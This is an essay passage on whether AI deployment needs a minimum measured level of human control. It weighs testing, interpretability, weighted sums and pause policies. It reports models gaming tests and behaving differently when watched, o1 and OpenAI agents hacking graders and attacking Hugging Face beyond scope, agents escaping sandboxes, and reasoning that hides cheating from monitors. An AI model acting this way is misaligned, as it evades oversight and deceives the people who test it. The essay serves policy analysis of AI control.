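Rudin describes a program that New York City's medical examiner used to analyse samples containing DNA from several people. After a federal judge ordered the office to disclose the source code, doubts about the program's accuracy emerged, and it eventually went out of use. The judge later noted estimates that the chance of a wrong conclusion could exceed 50% when four or more people had contributed to a sample. Better tests might have caught this without anyone reading the code, and Rudin calls for those too. The program was also ordinary software, which experts can read, and they would have learned much less from the weights of a neural network.

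Even good tests can miss rare failures. If a lender tests a model on 3,000 applications and sees no serious failure, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The model could still fail on up to about 1,000 of a million applications.

Tests are even less reliable if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares testing a model for deceit with asking someone whether he is a terrorist. The answer may be of some use, but nobody would rely on it. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which models recognised that they were being tested and passed tests they would otherwise have failed. The memo also describes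 a hacking exercise in which one of the target servers failed to start. OpenAI's o1 broke into the program running the whole exercise and copied the answer from there. Someone who looked only at the score would have recorded a success. The memo collects bad cases, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

People still rely on many things they don't understand, as long as those things have passed good tests. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over more than 70 years although nobody fully understands how it works. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) adds that physicists used some computer simulations whose steps they couldn't follow in practice. If an opaque diagnostic tool has saved lives in a proper trial, a rule that bans it for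 being opaque will lead to preventable deaths.

Metformin is a good objection to requiring a minimum of transparency, but its use is easy to control. A doctor can change the dose, a patient can stop taking it, and a regulator can withdraw it. The drug sold in pharmacies is also the same molecule that was tested, whereas developers keep updating their models. A well-run trial can therefore make up for a lot of opacity in a narrow model that nobody alters afterwards, such as one that marks fractures on X-rays. A trial is much weaker evidence about an agent that uses tools and meets situations the trial didn't include.

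### Finding and repairing them

The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Amodei describes an auditing exercise in which more than one team found the planted flaw. Some did so with the help of tools for examining the model's internals, but the essay doesn't compare them with teams that lacked those tools. Repairs are harder. Basu and colleagues tried to correct cases in which a model had missed medical hazards, and most of their attempts failed.

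Developers have had similar trouble with models in public use. MIRI cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after xAI told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said he had tried adjusting the chatbot's instructions without success and complained that the problem was in the underlying model. MIRI concludes that developers can only patch such faults by trial and error.

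These cases show that people often lack control, but they don't show that control is useless. If control means the share of planted faults that people find and repair in time, the second premise is true almost by definition. But it is then unclear whether any powerful model would score well.

Another objection is that human reasons are opaque too. Schliesser points out that people often can't see into one another's minds and have no access to many of the processes in their own brains. If a lender may employ a loan officer whose real reasons nobody can check, it seems unfair to demand more transparency from a model.

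A manager can control a loan officer without reading her mind, because he can question her, overrule her, limit the size of the loans she approves or dismiss her. She also handles only a small part of the work. If one of a lender's 50 loan officers is prejudiced against a neighbourhood and they all have equal workloads, about 2% of the applicants from there will meet that prejudice, compared with all of them if the lender's only model has it. The comparison with people is more useful for setting the minimum standard of control. The lender could plant errors in files that its loan officers decide, measure how many it finds and reverses, and require at least the same result for any model that replaces them.

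But human overseers often fail. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, people given no explanation or sources accepted 78% of an assistant's wrong answers. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that users can't meaningfully oversee agents unless they can judge what the agents can do and where the risks lie.

Specialists struggle too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, one agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, then decided to continue because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. That reasoning was readable, but investigators read it only afterwards. They had so much evidence that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Evan Hubinger, who leads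 a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, has written that auditing models is starting to get really hard.

This counts heavily against rules such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight without setting a pass mark. Requiring a minimum score for measured control avoids the problem, because a model scores low when its overseers fail. Suppose the minimum is 75% and a lender's clerk overrules half of the errors that testers plant. A second clerk who also catches half would bring the total to 75% if their misses were unrelated, but both would probably miss the same difficult cases. If so, the lender would have to improve the procedure or choose another model.

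### Harm that nobody can undo

A lender can reverse most wrong refusals, so the loan model is a poor example for the third premise. Rudin gives a better one, a leaked database of faces or voices. The people in it have no recourse because they can't change their biometrics. A developer whose model is stolen has no recourse either, because it can't make the thieves delete their copies.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack also tried to hack the program that graded them. No one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that more capable agents with similar faults could cause a catastrophe. In September, he feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast, not a measurement, though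 Amodei has unusual access to unreleased models. The premise holds even if the forecast is wrong, as long as the chance of permanent harm is too large to ignore.

Delay can also do permanent harm. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If better models speed up medical research, some people will die while developers wait for a model to pass a test of control. A defender of the minimum can't dismiss these deaths by calling delay cautious.

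One reply is that people can still use the models that pass, so excluding a model loses only the benefit it would have provided beyond the best permitted one. Another is that a delay ends when the model passes, while some of the failures that control is meant to prevent are permanent. These replies are convincing if a permitted model is nearly as good or the wait is short, but weaker if the excluded model could do something valuable that no other model can and nobody knows how to make it controllable.

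### Whether control can wait

In a June 2026 editorial in *Science*, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West argued for acting early. *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (Pettersen, 2026) quotes their warning that people may come to depend on systems they can neither understand adequately nor guide effectively. Horvitz and West also warn that AI systems now help to design other AI systems in cycles that can outpace human understanding. TechRadar reports their view that even partial understanding is useful if it helps people catch risks before these become too deeply embedded to undo. They don't ask anyone to understand every parameter.

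Training can also remove control that people already have over a model. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents may plan and coordinate more efficiently in compressed formats that people can't read. Training for a particular capability can make their reasoning less readable and can accidentally teach them to hide messages in it. Oversight could then stop working before anyone has found a replacement. GPT-6 Astra is at least a partial example, because its shorter reasoning made it harder to monitor than its predecessor.

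GPT-2 XL is a counterexample. Cammarata can now assign a main meaning to far more of its neurons than he could in 2023, so a model can become easier to understand long after its developer has finished it. But Hindustan Times cautions that it is too early to tell whether his approach will work on frontier models, which have millions of neurons. Developers will also usually have replaced an old model by the time researchers understand it.

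For this reason Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. In 2025 he expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, but he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. If both estimates were right, such AI could arrive three to nine years before interpretability could reliably diagnose it.

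The fourth premise is more convincing for some kinds of control than for others. Before using a model, and often afterwards, a lender can add an appeals procedure, an activity log or a switch that cuts off the model's tools. Readable reasoning and sparse connections depend on how the model is trained. A rule could therefore require some results before anyone uses a model and others before its developer begins a large training run. Anthropic already does something like the second. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company assesses how a significant new algorithm affects safety and monitorability before using it in training.

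### A minimum or a weighted sum

Someone could accept all four premises and still prefer to weigh control against performance. Suppose a regulator is comparing three models on value, a score for how useful each one is, and control, the share of planted faults that people find and repair in time.

| Model | Value | Control | Value + 50 × control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 0.60 | 125 |
| B | 90 | 0.80 | 130 |
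| C | 82 | 0.90 | 127 |

B has the highest total, but A would overtake it if A's developer raised A's value above 100, even if A became no easier to control. A model that nobody could control would win with a value above 130. The weight also affects the result. A wins if the weight is below 25, and C wins if it is above 80, so a company that could set the weight could use it to pick the winner.

With a minimum of 0.75, A fails whatever its value. B and C both pass, and B is the better choice because it is more valuable. Putting control first therefore means choosing the best-performing model among those that pass, not the most controllable one, which would be C.

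B's measured control of 0.80 is only an estimate. If testers planted 96 faults, the 95% margin of error is about 0.08, so the true figure could be as low as 0.72. A strict regulator would require the lower bound to reach 0.75. That would exclude B and leave C, which has a lower bound of about 0.84 after the same number of tests but provides 8 points less value. B's lower bound would just reach 0.75 if its developer tested 250 planted faults and the success rate stayed the same. The stricter rule therefore gives a developer who wants to release the model a reason to run more tests.

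It is fair to ask why a regulator should reject a model with a control of 0.74 no matter how much good it could do. The weighted sum has a respectable justification. Write *V* for value, *c* for control, *p* for the chance that a model has a serious fault that its tests missed, and *D* for the damage if nobody repairs it. Then

expected net value = *V* − *p* · *D* · (1 − *c*)

If *p* · *D* is 50 for every model, this ranks them exactly as the weighted sum does. But a more capable model can usually do more damage. Suppose the damage is proportional to value, so that *D* = *d* · *V*. Then

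expected net value = *V* · [1 − *p* · *d* · (1 − *c*)]

When the part in square brackets is negative, raising *V* makes the result worse, so no amount of performance can compensate for the lack of control. That happens whenever

*c* < 1 − 1/(*p* · *d*)

Here *p* · *d* is the expected damage from using the model with no control, as a multiple of the model's value. The minimum is 0.75 if *p* · *d* is 4 and 0.90 if it is 10, and there is no minimum if it is 1 or less. The case for a binding minimum therefore depends on the third premise and on damage growing with capability. It is strong for an agent that could attack computer networks and almost nonexistent for a program that recommends films.

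The same formula gives C a better result than B (49 against 18 when *p* · *d* is 4), so extra control still has value above the minimum. Ranking the models that pass by performance alone would ignore that value. A regulator could combine the two approaches by excluding every model below the minimum and scoring the rest with a weighted sum.

Nobody can estimate *p* or *d* well for a frontier model, so the right minimum and the right weight are equally uncertain. A fixed minimum has the advantage that outsiders can check whether a company kept to it. The minimum should apply to each ability separately, since B's 0.80 might be the average of 0.95 for correcting the model and 0.65 for stopping it.

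### How strict the published proposals are

Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes is weaker than a minimum because it applies only when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. If A is a black box, her rule would allow it, since neither B nor C matches its value. Under her rule, transparency matters only when models perform equally well. She also accepts exceptions for models that are 100% accurate or whose results people can easily check. But she expects ties in performance to be common for tabular data, so her rule and a minimum might often lead to the same loan model.

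Horvitz and West's stated aim is to keep enough insight for meaningful oversight. That is compatible with a minimum level of transparency, but a regulator would still have to decide what test result counts as "enough".

Amodei has moved towards supporting a minimum standard. In 2025 he called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful AI works, but he opposed a law requiring companies to examine their models' internals, because it wasn't clear what such a law should specify. By September 2026 he was suggesting checkpoints. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* explains that once a model reached a given level of capability, its developer would need evidence of specific safety properties before continuing to develop it or releasing it.

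On 30 November, he developed this into a proposal for legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and regulators could block the training or use of models that exceeded them without matching improvements in safety. A requirement that rises with capability makes sense if damage also grows with capability. But the essay gives no values for the thresholds. Safety is also different from control, since a company might show that its model rarely misbehaves without showing that anyone could correct or stop it if it did.

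MIRI takes the strictest position. In its memo, it describes a widespread belief in the field that current techniques can't make superintelligent AI safe, and recommends a website that argues for a regulatory solution. On this view, a superintelligent model would fail any sensible minimum for now, so its possible benefits are irrelevant. Li, Feng and Sun are also concerned with stopping and overriding systems, but their position paper on controllability deals with agents that already exist.

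### Cheating on a minimum

Any score that decides whether a company may sell its product gives the company a reason to cheat. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but can't see how to specify one that would be hard to game. He adds that Anthropic has already written a safety framework to satisfy a law, SB 53, in addition to its own policy.

A minimum strengthens the temptation for developers just below it. Under the weighted sum, raising control by 0.01 adds half a point of value whatever the starting score. Under a minimum of 0.75, the same increase gives a developer at 0.74 a product but achieves nothing for one at 0.60. Developers just below the minimum would also be tempted to train on the test. Such training could produce a result like that of the experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which a penalised model learned to write harmless-looking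 reasoning while it cheated.

The regulator can make cheating harder by having outsiders choose the planted faults after training ends, keep them secret and use new ones each time. Outsiders also need access, and Amodei has proposed embedded evaluators, independent testers who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to the idea, but thezvi reports that the access so far falls short of what they promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

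Even limited access has been useful. In a pilot review in 2026, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had repaired all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the repairs. A binding minimum would have to require outside verification of such repairs.

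Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that the regulator could become the weak point. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei discusses how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also fears that large companies would write the rules and use them to keep others out. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to frontier companies, which partly answers the second concern. A published test with a fixed pass mark would also leave officials less room for favouritism than a power to block whatever they judged too risky, though companies could still lobby over the pass mark.

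### Rivals who won't wait

A company that holds back its model while its competitors release theirs may lose customers without making anyone safer. Anthropic wrote a version of this objection into its policy in February 2026. It dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

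If the objection were simply true, no leading company would have held anything back this year. Both OpenAI and Anthropic did.

| Company | Decision | Length | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | stopped training its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | its own security tests and repairs |
| OpenAI | halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September | no fixed end | a balance between capability and unauthorised behaviour |
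| Anthropic | delayed the first stage of training its next model | at least six weeks | its own satisfaction with its progress |
| Anthropic | paused general release of new frontier models | no fixed end | better detection of misuse |

OpenAI stopped training after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It then set teams of agents to try to escape from their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training. This is good evidence for the second premise, because the ability to stop gave the company time to look for unknown faults. But OpenAI decided for itself when the repairs were good enough, and it didn't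 announce that training had resumed until three weeks later.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra followed safety concerns from OpenAI's researchers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. If that paraphrase is accurate, OpenAI's approach was closer to a weighted sum than a minimum. Under a minimum, extra capability wouldn't have counted in the model's favour until its behaviour was acceptable.

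Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It postponed the work from November to January to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits its developers' intentions and human values. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and that its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened.

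So investors don't always punish a company for slowing down, but one morning's rise is weak evidence that they would tolerate a long wait. The same essay also called for laws that would bind Anthropic's competitors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei describing the delays as costly.

Other companies kept going. If Freedom Bunker is right, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Voluntary restraint also depends on companies admitting to problems. KTVU notes that Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that a Gemini model had broken into three companies during a security test in May.

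If the minimum covered only public release, a company could pause a release and still use the model internally to help build a more capable one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can contribute to its successors, with an exception for safety work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short. He supposes that AI will reach a critical level of capability after six more generations of Claude. Six waits would total 84 days under Anthropic's version and 360 to 540 days under the proposed law. The actual delay could be shorter, because older models and human researchers could keep working during the waits.

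A waiting period also doesn't require a minimum level of control, because it ends on a set date whether or not anyone has learned how to correct the model. None of the decisions in the table came with a published figure that the model had to reach, so they show that companies will sometimes wait, but not that they will wait for a particular test result.

How much of an obstacle competition is to setting a minimum depends on how long companies would need to meet it. Amodei says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and puts their lead over Chinese ones at 6 to 12 months, according to Mathur. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. A national law that applied to every American frontier company would remove the problem of competition between them. Competition with China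 would remain manageable if a few months of extra work were enough to meet the minimum.

Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than the lead he describes for the United States. In 2025 he had hoped that export controls on advanced chips would give the country a lead of one or two years, part of which it could "spend" on making models easier to understand. He now also wants coordination with China, but he still considers stopping or pausing development neither feasible nor desirable. This is hard to reconcile with MIRI's claim that Anthropic has voiced support for a coordinated halt.

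In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any American lead. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, and then as slowly as it could without losing. If Lifland is right about the time needed, the competition objection defeats a purely national minimum but supports an international one. Until someone sets a figure and measures how far current models fall short of it, nobody can say whether meeting it would take closer to six weeks or to many years.
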